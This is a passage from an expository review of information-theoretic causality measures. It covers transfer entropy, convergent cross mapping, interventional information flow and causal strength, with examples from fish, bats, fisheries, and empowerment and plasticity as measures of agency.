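| Towards the partition only | Replica (0.046) | Replica (0.070) |
| Across the tank only | Fish (below 0.0001) | Replica (0.0008) |
| Up and down only | Replica (0.006) | Fish (0.001) |
| On all three axes | Fish (below 0.0001) | Fish (0.004) |

Net transfer entropy pointed to the true leader all ten times, and nine of these results were significant. But the tests were one-tailed, which assumes the investigator already knows which direction to expect. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values and leave eight of the ten significant. That is still a good result, and the strongest evidence from these experiments that transfer entropy can recover a known direction. The choice of variable also matters, since a camera above the tank would have missed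 the fish's lead in the up-and-down condition.

When the replica followed the fish across the tank, transfer entropy from the replica to the fish also rose. Kim and colleagues attribute this to positive feedback between the two. The rise could also occur because the analysis included only one past position of the fish, and the position of a replica that trails the fish reflects where the fish was earlier.

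The experiment also included pairs of live fish with no assigned leader, one in the middle of the tank and one in a side compartment. Net transfer entropy ran from the side fish to the middle one on both axes (one-tailed p = 0.024 and 0.033). The middle fish had several times as much room, so this asymmetry might come from the tank's layout rather than from leadership.

An animal can't influence a preprogrammed robot, but it may not respond to the robot either. In an experiment that Porfiri reviews, zebrafish received one of four doses of caffeine, including zero, and saw a small shoal of preprogrammed replicas. Net transfer entropy from the replicas to the fish was significant at only two doses. At the other two, the measure may have missed an influence, or the fish may have ignored the replicas.

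A net transfer entropy near zero can mean that two animals influence each other about equally or that neither influences the other. Porfiri's group exposed zebrafish to a replica of a predator, the red tiger oscar, and found a net flow of information from the replica to the zebrafish. With a live oscar they found no significant net flow, which Porfiri interprets as mutual influence, but they found none with a plain moving rod either. To distinguish strong mutual influence from no influence, Porfiri suggests calculating the sum of the two transfer entropies as well as their difference.

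*Ecology of fear in highly invasive fish revealed by robots* uses a robotic predator to change how mosquitofish and tadpoles interact. The study found that the two species influenced each other's use of space when the robot was absent. When it was present, only the tadpoles responded to the mosquitofish, and the paper concludes that the robot kept the mosquitofish from chasing the tadpoles. Because introducing the robot is an intervention, the experiment can show that the robot changed the pattern of influence. But if both species reacted to the robot, it could also be a common cause of their movements.

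### A school of fish turning round

Averages over a whole recording can hide a change of leader. In *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017), Crosato, Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated transfer entropy at each moment. They filmed groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank over ten one-hour trials and recorded 455 occasions when the whole group reversed direction.

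Ordinary transfer entropy is an average over all moments and can't be negative, but its value at a single moment, called local transfer entropy, can be. Suppose a fish's own past gives it a 4% chance of turning in the next moment. If we also know that a neighbour has already turned, the chance is 16%, and if we know that it hasn't, the chance is 2%. When the fish does turn, the local transfer entropy from the neighbour is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits if the neighbour had already turned and log₂(2/4) = −1 bit if it had not. The second value is negative because the neighbour's behaviour made the turn look half as likely as it did from the fish's own past alone.

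Crosato and colleagues found that, across the 455 turns, fish that had already turned were informative about those that were turning, while fish that had not yet turned were misinformative. As a source, the first fish to turn had only a positive peak in transfer entropy, the last had only a negative one, and the three in between had both. Average transfer entropy was highest at a delay of 0.12 seconds, which could reflect the fish's reaction time. Positive transfer entropy was strongest towards fish behind the source.

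"Misinformative" describes the effect on an outside observer's prediction and doesn't imply that one fish deceives another. The first fish to turn is a leader only in that its turn helps to predict the others. The results also don't show which neighbour a fish responds to, because transfer entropy between pairs includes indirect links. The source variable was the difference between the two fish's headings, so some of the measured transfer may come from the target's own heading.

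Predictive leadership may also differ from social rank. Crosato and colleagues mention a study that inferred a leadership network in flocks of up to ten pigeons from correlations between their velocities. Later work showed that this network did not match the birds' social hierarchy. Similarly, the "dictators" among Marko's monkeys may not have been the highest-ranking animals.

### Bats in a cave

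Researchers studying wild animals usually don't know which animal is leading and have little data. Orange and Abaid (2015), in *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, filmed ten pairs of bats along 12 metres of a cave in Jinan, China. They measured steering by the curvature of each flight path. The rear bat often seemed to repeat the front bat's path, so they also calculated transfer entropy with a delay equal to the time the rear bat took to reach the same place, between 0.44 and 0.92 seconds.

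Transfer entropy from front to rear with this delay had the highest average, but it did not differ significantly from transfer entropy in the other direction (p = 0.30) or between bats that had flown at different times and so could not have interacted (p = 0.44). Without the delay, transfer entropy in both directions was about the same as for these mismatched pairs. Porfiri cites the study as support for the idea that information passes from the front bat to the rear one, which is more than the results justify.

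The recordings were very short. A bat flying at 5 metres per second covers 12 metres in 2.4 seconds, or 96 time steps at the sampling rate used, but ten bins for curvature give 1,000 possible combinations of past and next values. Orange and Abaid acknowledge this weakness. They estimate that 12 pairs would have been enough for a significant result, which seems optimistic given the p-values.

Roy, Howes and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Interactions between Flying Bat Pairs Using Model-Free Methods*, found significant coupling in the opposite direction, with the rear bat's turning influencing the front bat's in flights without obstacles. Bats navigate by calls that other bats can hear, so a bat in front may respond to one behind it. *Effects of Echolocation Calls on the Interactions of Bat Pairs* found information transfer between gray bats in speed and turning, but none in heading. These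 studies suggest that flying bats influence each other, but they don't establish a general rule about which bat leads.

### A history that already contains its driver

Roy and colleagues used convergent cross mapping alongside transfer entropy. Sugihara, May and colleagues introduced cross mapping in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012) because they believed that Granger's test fails for many ecosystems. The test requires what they call separability, meaning that the source must hold information about the target's future that is missing from the target's own past.

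This condition can fail in a deterministic system, where the present state fixes the future. By Takens' theorem, enough past values of one variable can generally be used to reconstruct the state of the whole system. If foxes affect rabbits, a long enough record of rabbit numbers therefore contains the information about foxes that matters for predicting those numbers.

Sugihara and colleagues illustrate this with two interacting species, whose numbers X and Y change by fixed rules. For the first species,

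next X = 3.8·X·(1 − X) − 0.02·X·Y

and for the second,

next Y = 3.5·Y·(1 − Y) − 0.1·X·Y

Rearranging the first equation gives

Y = [3.8·(1 − X) − (next X)/X] / 0.02

If X goes from 0.5 to 0.944, for example, Y must have been 0.6 at the first step. The second equation then gives the next Y, and the first gives the X after that. Two successive values of X therefore predict the third exactly, so a record of Y can't improve the prediction. By Granger's test, Y has no effect on X, although changing Y would change X.

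In Marko's terms, Y has no free information to send. Correlation doesn't help either. In a simulation of 1,000 steps, the two species rose and fell together for some stretches and moved in opposite directions for others, and their overall correlation was only 0.005.

### Convergent cross mapping

Cross mapping turns this problem into a test. If a driver leaves traces in the target's history, an analyst should be able to use that history to estimate the driver. To test whether sea temperature drives sardines, the analyst proceeds as follows:

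1. Describe each year by a short sardine history, such as that year's catch and the catches of the two previous years.
2. For a given year, find the other years with the most similar sardine histories.
3. Look up the sea temperatures in those years and average them, giving closer matches more weight. The result is an estimate of the given year's temperature.
4. Do this for every year and correlate the estimates with the actual temperatures. This correlation is the cross-map skill.
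5. Repeat the procedure with longer stretches of the record and see whether the skill improves.

The improvement in the last step is the "convergence" in the method's name. A longer record contains closer matches, so the estimates should improve if sardine histories carry traces of temperature. The test works backward from effect to cause, so estimating temperature from sardines provides evidence that temperature drives sardines. If sardines don't affect temperature, the temperature record can't reveal the state of the sardine population.

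Sugihara and colleagues tested cross mapping on a simulation of five species, in which three affected one another and also drove the other two. The method correctly identified every link and its direction, and found no link between the two driven species even though they shared the same drivers. Its skill was 1.00 among the first three species, and between 0.13 and 0.60 for their effects on the other two.

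### Protozoa, sardines and anchovies

The first real data came from a laboratory experiment with two single-celled organisms, the predator *Didinium* and its prey *Paramecium*. Cross mapping detected influence in both directions, with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.9. It estimated the predator from the prey better than the prey from the predator, which Sugihara and colleagues take to mean that the predator controls the prey more strongly than the reverse. Detecting influence in both directions is a useful check on the method, since a predator must affect the prey it eats and also depends on it. Which influence is stronger is less certain, because a difference in noise between the two series could also make one easier to estimate.

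The other example was a long-standing dispute about fisheries. In twentieth-century California, sardine catches were high when anchovy catches were low, and vice versa. Some researchers thought the species competed, while others thought they responded differently to the same environmental changes. An earlier analysis had linked sardines to sea temperature, but the relationship disappeared when later researchers added data up to 2009.

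Cross mapping found no significant link between sardines and anchovies. Both catch records contained information about sea temperature, with correlations below 0.4, but temperature contained no detectable information about either fish. Sugihara and colleagues conclude that the two species don't interact and that temperature weakly drives both, or stands in for other environmental conditions that do. They add that the effect of temperature depends on the state of the population, so managers shouldn't use a fixed temperature rule to set sardine catches.

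The evidence that temperature affects the fish is stronger than the evidence against competition. The method correctly found no effect of fish on sea temperature, which makes the effect it found in the other direction more credible. But failing to find signs of competition in about 70 years of catches doesn't prove that there is none. Catches also depend on how much people fish, although the paper's supplement includes supporting results from data that don't come from fisheries.

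### Synchrony, seasons and noise

Sugihara and colleagues point out a serious limitation of their own method. If one variable drives another very strongly, the driven variable simply follows the driver. Each can then be used to estimate the other, so a one-way influence looks like a two-way one. Analysts must therefore rule out this synchrony before they infer mutual influence.

*Distinguishing time-delayed causal interactions using convergent cross mapping* later extended the method to deal with this problem by testing different time lags. An effect comes after its cause, so a driven series should be best at estimating earlier values of its driver. If a series is instead best at estimating later values of the other, the apparent influence is probably a product of synchrony. The paper tested the extension on simulations, a laboratory predator and its prey, and records of temperature and greenhouse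 gases from an Antarctic ice core. The extension requires measurements frequent enough to show the delay.

Convergent cross mapping can mistake a shared seasonal cycle for influence between species. Suppose two insect species never interact but follow the same yearly cycle, which accounts for 80% of the variation in each. The time of year can be inferred from one species' recent history and then used to estimate the other. If the history reveals the season perfectly, the cross-map skill approaches √0.8, or about 0.89. Skill also improves with a longer record, so testing for convergence doesn't catch the mistake.

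One remedy is to make surrogate data that keep the average yearly cycle of each series and shuffle only the departures from it. If a link is real, the original data should show more predictive skill than the surrogates. This works less well for slow, irregular swings like those of sardines and anchovies, because 70 years of data contain only a few of them.

Noise makes any weak influence hard to recover from its traces. In the two-species example, recording X as 0.945 instead of 0.944 changes the formula's result for Y from 0.6 to 0.5, because dividing by the small coupling of 0.02 magnifies the error. Cross mapping averages over similar histories instead of solving the equations, but the traces it relies on are just as faint. Sugihara and colleagues accept that noise and short records limit convergence in real data, so they only require that prediction skill increase with the length of the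 record.

Random events within an ecosystem can make Granger's test more useful. If storms keep changing the number of predators, the prey's history no longer contains all the information about the predators, so a record of the predators can again improve predictions of the prey. Sugihara and colleagues therefore present cross mapping as a complement to Granger's test, for systems that are largely deterministic. Cross mapping needs no equations for the ecosystem, but it still relies on assumptions. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* points out that methods called "model-free" typically still rely on statistical models.

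## When do they report influence that is absent, or miss influence that is there?

Longer recordings and better estimators reduce chance errors, but some mistakes would remain even if an analyst knew every probability exactly. Most of these occur either because the recording leaves out something that matters or because the processes are so closely tied that the target's own past already contains what the source contributes.

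### A cause outside the recording

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin at every step, and the result reaches X one step later and Y two steps later:

Xₜ = Cₜ₋₁

Yₜ = Cₜ₋₂

Suppose X and Y both copy a series of independent fair coin flips, with Y one step behind X. Each Y then equals the previous X. Y's own past does not help predict it, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit per step, the maximum for a binary target. The transfer entropy from Y to X is zero. A perfect one-way link from X to Y would produce the same values, but here overwriting X would leave Y unchanged. Swapping the two delays would reverse the apparent influence, because its direction depends only on which series copies the flips first.

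If the analyst also records the coin accurately and conditions on its past, the transfer entropy falls to zero. But if one entry in ten is wrong, conditioning on the record still leaves 0.47 bits from X to Y, because X reveals which entries are wrong. Collecting more data doesn't remove this remainder.

### Influence that two sources carry jointly

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows*, give two examples based on exclusive-or, written ⊕, which is 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. In one example, X is a series of fair coin tosses and

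Yₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁

Neither X's past nor Y's past alone gives any information about the next Y, but together they determine it completely. Adding X's past to Y's therefore provides 1 bit, which is the transfer entropy from X to Y. Adding Y's past to X's would credit the same bit to Y. James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy overestimates the flow from X, because it credits X alone with information that X and Y provide only together.

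This is a fair objection to the word "transfer", but the number isn't misleading about influence, because changing any one X would always change the next Y.

In the other example, X and Y are both series of coin tosses, and they jointly determine a third series:

Zₜ = Xₜ₋₁ ⊕ Yₜ₋₁

Here the transfer entropies from X to Z and from Y to Z are both zero, although X and Y together determine Z exactly. Any two of the three series are independent, so a network diagram based on pairs would show three unconnected nodes. Conditioning on the other source raises each value from zero to 1 bit. This reveals both influences, but the two values can't be separate contributions, because they add up to 2 bits and Z has only 1 bit of entropy.

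Conditioning on a third variable removes the information it shares with the source, but it also adds any information that only the two together provide. According to James and colleagues, the usual mistake is to think of conditioning only as subtraction. They suggest replacing ordinary network diagrams with hypergraphs, in which one link can join three or more nodes.

### Separating unique from joint information

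Partial information decomposition is an attempt to split the information that two sources give about a target into four parts. For transfer entropy, the sources are X's past and Y's past, and the target is Y's present value. The parts must satisfy

information from both = redundant + unique to X + unique to Y + synergistic

information from X alone = redundant + unique to X

information from Y alone = redundant + unique to Y

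Redundant information is what either source would provide by itself. Subtracting the last line from the first gives

transfer entropy from X to Y = unique to X + synergistic

When Y copies X, a series of coin tosses, the transfer entropy is 1 bit, all of it unique to X. In the first exclusive-or example it is also 1 bit, but all of it is synergistic, so transfer entropy alone can't distinguish the two cases.

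The three equations don't determine the four unknowns. Suppose each source is a separate coin toss and the target records both, so it contains 2 bits. The equations hold if each source provides 1 unique bit, which is the natural answer, but they also hold if 1 bit is redundant, 1 bit is synergistic and nothing is unique. The second answer seems absurd for two unrelated coins, but ruling it out requires also defining what it means for two sources to provide the *same* information. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and James and colleagues noted that none had broad acceptance.

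James, Mansante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, use a definition from cryptography to measure the information unique to X, which they call intrinsic flow. In this definition, Alice sees X's past, Bob sees Y's present value, and an eavesdropper sees Y's past. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which Alice and Bob can agree on a secret key by talking in public. If Y copies X's coin tosses, each toss can serve as a bit of the key, so the intrinsic flow is 1 bit. In the exclusive-or example, Alice and Bob hold unrelated bits and can't agree on a key, so the flow is entirely synergistic. If X and Y alternate between 0 and 1 in step, the eavesdropper already knows what Alice and Bob know, so the flow is entirely shared.

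The exact key rate is hard to calculate, so they use an upper bound, which is the smallest conditional mutual information that any blurring of the eavesdropper's data can produce. In one of their examples, three variables take the values 0 and 1 and follow the exclusive-or rule half the time, and otherwise all three equal 2 or all three equal 3. Two of them share 1.5 bits, or 0.5 bits for someone who knows the third. If that person stops distinguishing 0 from 1, the shared information falls to zero, so none of it belongs to the pair alone. In other systems the bound may be higher than the true key rate, which would make the intrinsic flow look too large and the synergistic flow too small.

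### Sampling too slowly

Slow sampling can do more than shift influence into the same-instant term. Suppose X is a series of coin tosses, Z copies X one step late, and Y copies Z one step late. With histories of two recorded steps, the transfer entropies in bits are:

| Link | Every step recorded | Every second step recorded |
|---|---|---|
| X→Z | 1 | 0 |
| Z→Y | 1 | 0 |
| X→Y, conditional on Z | 0 | 1 |

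In the last column, Z, which passes on each toss, appears unconnected to X or Y, and X appears to act on Y directly. This is because the analyst recorded Z only at steps when it did not hold the relevant toss.

Slow sampling can also hide a loop altogether. If X and Y each copy the other's previous value with a 10% error rate, and every step is recorded, 0.21 bits flow in each direction. If only every second step is recorded, each series appears to repeat its own last recorded value with an 18% error rate, and all measures of influence between them are zero, including the same-instant term. The skipped values are in effect missing variables. Granger named both missing variables and slow recording as sources of apparently instantaneous causality.

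### Noise in the measurements

Noise in a recording weakens real links and can also create false ones in the opposite direction. Consider again the linear example in which X keeps 0.9 of its previous value and each Y is the previous X plus noise of variance 1. The true transfer entropy is 0.26 bits from X to Y and zero from Y to X. Now suppose the instrument that records X adds random errors, which affect only the record. With unlimited histories, the results in bits are:

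| Variance of the errors, relative to X | X→Y | Y→X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.022 |
| 9 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

The false flow arises because each Y is a second reading of X, which helps correct the errors in X's record and so predict its next entry. In the bottom row, an analyst who compared the two directions would wrongly conclude that Y drives X. Errors that large are extreme, but even the second row would suggest a two-way link where the influence runs only one way.

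### The same link in a busier system

The size of these measures also depends on how active the source is. Suppose X fires with probability q at each step, independently of the past, and Y copies X one step later with a 10% error rate:

| Firing probability q | Transfer entropy (bits) | Share of Y's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 5% |

The link is the same in every row. Transfer entropy can therefore rise when a neuron fires more during a task than at rest, even if the connection hasn't changed. Dividing by the target's entropy, as Quinn and colleagues did for motor cortex, doesn't solve the problem.

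We can instead calculate the link's capacity, which is 0.53 bits in all three rows. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe capacity as potential influence and mutual information as factual influence. They prefer the factual kind, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. Factual influence suits a study of what a connection contributed during a recording, but capacity is a better measure of what the connection could do.

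### A message that travels against the larger value

Even with perfect estimates and no missing variables, the direction of the larger Granger value can be opposite to the direction in which a message travels. Venkatesh and Grover, in a poster on Granger causality and information flow, show this with a communication scheme from 1966 that makes the best possible use of feedback:

1. The sender has a number that the receiver wants to know.
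2. The receiver reports its current estimate over a return link.
3. The sender transmits the difference between the number and the reported estimate.
4. The receiver uses what arrives to correct its estimate, and the cycle repeats.

A sender transmits a message to a receiver, which sends back its estimates of the message. If the return link is less noisy than the forward link, the estimates predict the sender's transmissions better than the transmissions predict the estimates, even though the message originates with the sender.

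The difference can be large. In a simplified version, the forward noise has variance 1, the return noise has variance 0.1, and the receiver always corrects its estimate by half of what arrives. With a long history, the flow from transmissions to estimates is 0.07 bits per step, even including the present transmission as Massey does, compared with 1.05 bits per step from estimates to transmissions.

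After enough steps, anyone who has seen the full history of both quantities already knows the message, so the message adds almost nothing to these rates. The larger flow is mostly noise from the forward link, which gets into the estimate and then affects the sender's next correction. The rates correctly describe prediction, but they don't measure how much of the message has arrived. Venkatesh and Grover also let the message drift over time, which makes the series stationary, and the larger flow still ran from receiver to sender.

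The scheme has been compared to the game Twenty Questions, in which one player's questions steer the other's answers, but the resemblance is loose. If every question halves the remaining possibilities, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, even to someone who knows the question, and the answer determines the next question. Transfer entropy then runs from the player who knows the object to the player who is guessing, in the same direction as the message. Feedback alone therefore doesn't cause the reversal.

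*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019) proposes tracking a specific message instead. The experimenter varies the message M from trial to trial and checks each link for information about M, both alone and in combination with other links at the same moment. The combinations are needed because a system can split M across links. For example, if one link carries a random key K and another carries M ⊕ K, neither carries information about M alone, but together they determine it. The paper proves that whenever an output depends on M, an unbroken path of such links connects the input to that output. Its method for finding this path assumes noiseless recordings of every transmission, including what each component stores for itself.

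### Setting a variable from outside

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem to tracing water in a river by adding a dye. Their measure, information flow, replaces observed probabilities with the probabilities that would follow from interventions. In the simplest case, it is the mutual information between X and Y when someone sets X at random, using the probabilities with which X normally takes each value. The general version also holds a chosen set of other variables S fixed:

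flow(X→Y | do(S)) = average of log₂ [ p(y | do(x), do(s)) / Σ p(x′ | do(s)) p(y | do(x′), do(s)) ]

where the sum runs over all possible values x′, and the average also uses the probabilities under intervention. In the example with the coin that reaches X before Y, this flow is zero from X to Y, as it should be.

Ay and Polani give a case in which no analysis of a recording could show whether X and Y influence each other. X and Y start with opposite values, either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and both switch at every step. Each may be copying the other's previous value or reversing its own. Both mechanisms produce identical recordings and zero transfer entropy, but the information flow is 1 bit if they copy each other and zero if they don't.

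Even when an influence is known to exist, recordings may not reveal its strength. In another of their examples, X and Y both copy the same coin, and Z copies X. In a variant, Z copies X only when X and Y agree and is otherwise random. X and Y always agree unless someone intervenes, so the two systems again produce identical recordings. With Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the original system and 0.31 bits in the variant.

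Intervening on one variable at a time can still miss an influence. In the second exclusive-or example, if the experimenter sets X at random and leaves Y as a coin toss, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of X, so the flow from X to Z is zero. If the experimenter also holds Y fixed, the flow is 1 bit.

### Cutting a connection

Janzing and colleagues intervene on connections instead of variables. To measure the strength of a link from X to Y, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding Y's end with random values that have the same overall frequencies as X but no connection to anything else. The strength is the divergence between the system's probabilities before and after the cut. If Z stands for all the other direct causes of Y, this equals the average of

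log₂ [ P(y | x, z) / Σ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ]

They apply this to the loop in which X and Y copy each other, with an error rate that can be as small as one likes. In bits per step:

| Error rate | Transfer entropy X→Y | Causal strength X→Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.99 |

As the two series copy each other more accurately, each one's own past predicts it better, and transfer entropy falls towards zero while the causal strength approaches 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues concede that perfect copying is a somewhat unfair test, since two series that never interact could produce the same recording. If the copying has occasional errors, the recording is enough to tell which series copies which, provided there are no hidden causes, but transfer entropy is still nearly zero.

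They also prove that

causal strength = conditional mutual information + a correction that is never negative

where the conditioning is on the target's other direct causes, and the correction is zero when those causes are independent of the source. If the analyst has recorded every relevant variable and conditions on the right ones, conditional transfer entropy can therefore understate direct influence but can't invent it. This gives a positive value more weight than a zero, but only when the record is complete. *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy* (2018) explains the correction as dealing with cases where a target's own past predicts it well without causing it. The paper adds that causal strength is an average, so it doesn't show how influence differs from one run of events to another.

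The two kinds of intervention can give different results. Suppose X copies a coin Z, and Y = X ⊕ Z. X and Z always match, so Y is always 0. A good controller can similarly keep a room's temperature constant by cancelling every disturbance. Because Y is constant, it has no entropy, so transfer entropy and directed information to Y are zero. Ay and Polani's flow from X to Y is also zero if Z is held fixed, because X then has only one value. But cutting the link from X to Y would make Y random, and the link's causal strength is 1 bit.

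Cutting one link at a time can also miss influence when a system has redundant links. Suppose a sender transmits one bit over three wires and the receiver takes the majority value. Cutting one wire changes nothing, because the other two still form a majority, so each wire has a strength of zero. The strength is 0.42 bits when two wires are cut together and one bit when all three are.

Janzing and colleagues say that the choice of measure may depend strongly on its purpose, and they don't claim that theirs is the only reasonable one. One can calculate their causal strength from a recording without cutting anything, but this requires knowing which variables act on which. Their method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it doesn't solve the problem of the unrecorded coin.

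### Transfer and effect

In the cellular automaton that Lizier and Prokopenko studied, patterns called gliders move across a regular background. Transfer entropy is high along their paths, where a neighbour's state helps predict a cell's next state beyond what the cell's own past can predict. Ay and Polani's information flow, which is measured by intervening on cells, is about as high in the background as in the gliders, because every cell follows the same rule everywhere. Tracking how the automaton carries information from place to place therefore requires transfer entropy, and finding what each cell affects requires information flow.

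Lizier and Prokopenko also found settings in which transfer entropy approximates information flow. When they conditioned on one past state of the target instead of 16, along with the other neighbour, the transfer entropy rose from 0.193 to 0.521 bits, almost the same as the information flow of 0.523 bits. They therefore advise using a long target history to study information transfer, and including only the past values that directly affect the next one to approximate causal effect. In the noisy copying loop, Y's own past has no direct effect on its next value, so this rule leaves it out, and the result is exactly the causal strength in the table above.

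It is hard to choose which variables to condition on without already knowing the causes. When Lizier and Prokopenko calculated ordinary transfer entropy from a cell two places away, too far to affect the target within one step, they found an apparent transfer that disappeared once they conditioned on the cells in between. They also warn that some combinations of events may never occur in a recording. For example, a short circuit may be able to start a fire only near flammable material. If the two occur together only when another cause of fire is also present, transfer entropy can't detect the link.

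### When directed information has a causal meaning

Raginsky (2011), in *Directed information and Pearl's causal calculus*, identifies conditions under which a recording is enough. Suppose it contains every relevant variable in the order in which the events happened, and that the outside disturbances acting on the variables are independent of one another. The causally conditioned probability from Massey's theory is then the probability that would follow from an intervention:

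P(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) = P(yⁿ | do(xⁿ))

The same holds with X and Y exchanged, allowing for the one-step delay. Massey's directed information from X to Y therefore equals the average of

log₂ [ P(xⁿ | yⁿ) / P(xⁿ | do(yⁿ)) ]

The directed information from X to Y measures the difference between what observing Y reveals about X and what setting Y would do to X. This difference is not the same as the strength of an effect. If it is zero, observing and setting Y give the same result, and an analyst can read the effect of Y on X directly from the recording. If it equals the whole mutual information between X and Y, Y has no effect on X.

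Raginsky extends the definition to a chosen subset of variables. For two clerks who copy the same coin toss, this version gives 0.32 bits in each direction, equal to their mutual information, which correctly indicates that neither affects the other. To find the effect of the first clerk's entry on the second, an analyst can adjust for the coin:

P(second | do(first)) = Σ P(second | first, coin) P(coin)

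where the sum runs over heads and tails. Raginsky proves that such an adjustment is correct exactly when the conditional directed information from the effect back to the cause, given the adjusting variables, is zero. The adjusting variables must not themselves be consequences of the cause. The coin meets this condition, and the formula gives heads for the second entry half the time whatever the first entry is forced to be.

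Using the theorem requires already knowing how the variables are connected. It can be used to determine when passive data are sufficient, but not to discover the connections. The data must also contain the relevant cases. In the earlier two-way loop, the sender copied every digit it received, so even an endless recording wouldn't show how the line would respond if the sender transmitted a different one.

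*An Information Theoretic Measure of Judea Pearl's Identifiability and Causal Influence* (2013) objects that Raginsky covers only one of the simplest cases in which passive data reveal a causal effect, and that his rules are less general than Pearl's. These are fair criticisms of the result's scope, though Raginsky presented it in a mostly expository paper, and they don't affect the theorem's correctness.

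### The defence as prediction

Many of these objections do not apply if the analyst treats transfer entropy and directed information only as measures of prediction. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to calling it a flow. *Directed Information Graphs* (2012) likewise justifies directed information by its value to a forecaster, much like the value of tips to the gambler described earlier.

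On this reading, most of the values above are not errors. In the hidden-coin example, someone who sees X before Y does save a full bit per step. In the noisy recordings, Y does help predict the next reading from X's instrument. But this holds only if the forecaster has the same variables, sampling and noise, and if the statistics stay the same, which they may not while an agent is learning.

The defence also doesn't cover acting on the result. The coin reaches X first, so X predicts Y perfectly, but setting X would not change Y, and X would then no longer predict it.

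## Does two-way information flow make something an agent?

An agent responds to its surroundings and acts on them, so information should flow both into and out of it. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both flows are greater than zero. They measure the outward flow using an older measure called empowerment.

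### Empowerment

Empowerment is the most information that a system's actions could send to its later observations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, treat the world between an organism's muscles and its senses as a channel and calculate the channel's capacity. For n actions in a row and the observation that follows them,

empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. If nothing happens by chance, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the organism can bring about. Suppose a robot in a corridor of five cells senses its position and can move left, move right or stay. From the middle cell it can reach three cells in one step, which gives 1.58 bits, and all five in two steps, which gives 2.32 bits. From an end cell the figures are 1 and 1.58 bits. If its wheels jam, its empowerment is zero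 everywhere.

Klyubin and colleagues propose empowerment as a general drive for organisms that have no more specific goal. For example, a bacterium with more sugar can reach more places, and players of the board game Othello do well by keeping many moves available. A robot with this drive would go to the middle of the corridor and stay there. Empowerment is calculated using hypothetical random actions, but the robot would not act at random. *Empowerment* (2013) also distinguishes the actions that achieve the capacity from those that an empowerment-seeking agent takes.

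The 2008 definition ignores what the organism actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Their imagined controller also chooses all n actions in advance, without observing what happens along the way.

In 2011 Philippe Capdepuy extended empowerment to agents that can react to each observation before they choose the next action. As Abel and colleagues present it, the maximum now runs over all such agents, and directed information replaces mutual information:

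empowerment = max I(Aⁿ → Oⁿ)

The replacement is necessary because, if we used mutual information, an agent would appear to influence coin tosses that it merely repeated, as in the useless channel described earlier. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses the version with feedback to measure the influence of a person who shares an environment with a robot. Allowing feedback never lowers the result, because the strategies available with feedback include every fixed sequence of actions.

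### Plasticity and its mirror

Abel and colleagues wanted a matching measure of the inward flow. They also wanted it to work for any stretch of time, since an agent may observe something early and act on it much later. Massey's sum requires two sequences of equal length that both start at the first step. Their generalised directed information allows separate windows. Write X[a:b] for the values of X from step a to step b. Then

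I(X[a:b] → Y[c:d]) = Σᵢ I(X[a:min(b,i)]; Yᵢ | X[1:a−1], Y[1:i−1])

with i running from the larger of a and c up to d. Each term is the information that the source's window so far gives about the target's present value, for someone who knows the target's past and everything the source did before its window began. If both windows cover the whole recording, the formula is Massey's.

Plasticity is this quantity from observations to actions:

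plasticity = max I(O[a:b] → A[c:d])

where the maximum runs over a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, the result is the actual flow in that environment. A machine that always does the same thing has zero plasticity, and so does one that follows a timetable or responds only to its own earlier actions.

Because plasticity is conditioned on past actions, it registers when an observation first affects behaviour but can miss how long the effect lasts. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin toss at step 1 and copies the result in its actions at steps 2 and 5. The plasticity from step 1 to step 5 is zero, because the action at step 2 has already revealed the result. If the agent had first copied the result at step 5, the plasticity would be 1 bit.

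Neuroscientists use "plasticity" for changes in neural circuits, and machine-learning researchers use it for a network's ability to keep learning. By Abel and colleagues' definition, a fixed table of responses that never learns can have the highest possible plasticity. They suggest variants that would be closer to the older meanings, replacing the agent's actions with its internal state or its current policy (its rule for choosing actions).

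The "mirror" in the paper's title is the symmetry between an agent and its environment. An agent is a rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment does the same for the next observation. Swapping the labels turns one into the other, so the agent's plasticity is the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. When Alice and Bob play poker, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is her empowerment and his plasticity.

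### A limit on the sum

The two generalised flows obey a version of the Masseys' conservation law, so together they can't exceed the information that either side is able to produce. If agent and environment each choose between two symbols at every step, the flows add up to at most 1 bit per step. (The paper's formula for the limit counts b − a steps in a window that contains b − a + 1, so it is one step too strict.)

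Abel and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides the light, so the mouse can only react. The lever becomes more reliable with each room until, in the last, the mouse controls the light completely and can learn nothing new from it. They conclude that designers of agents need to balance the two quantities.

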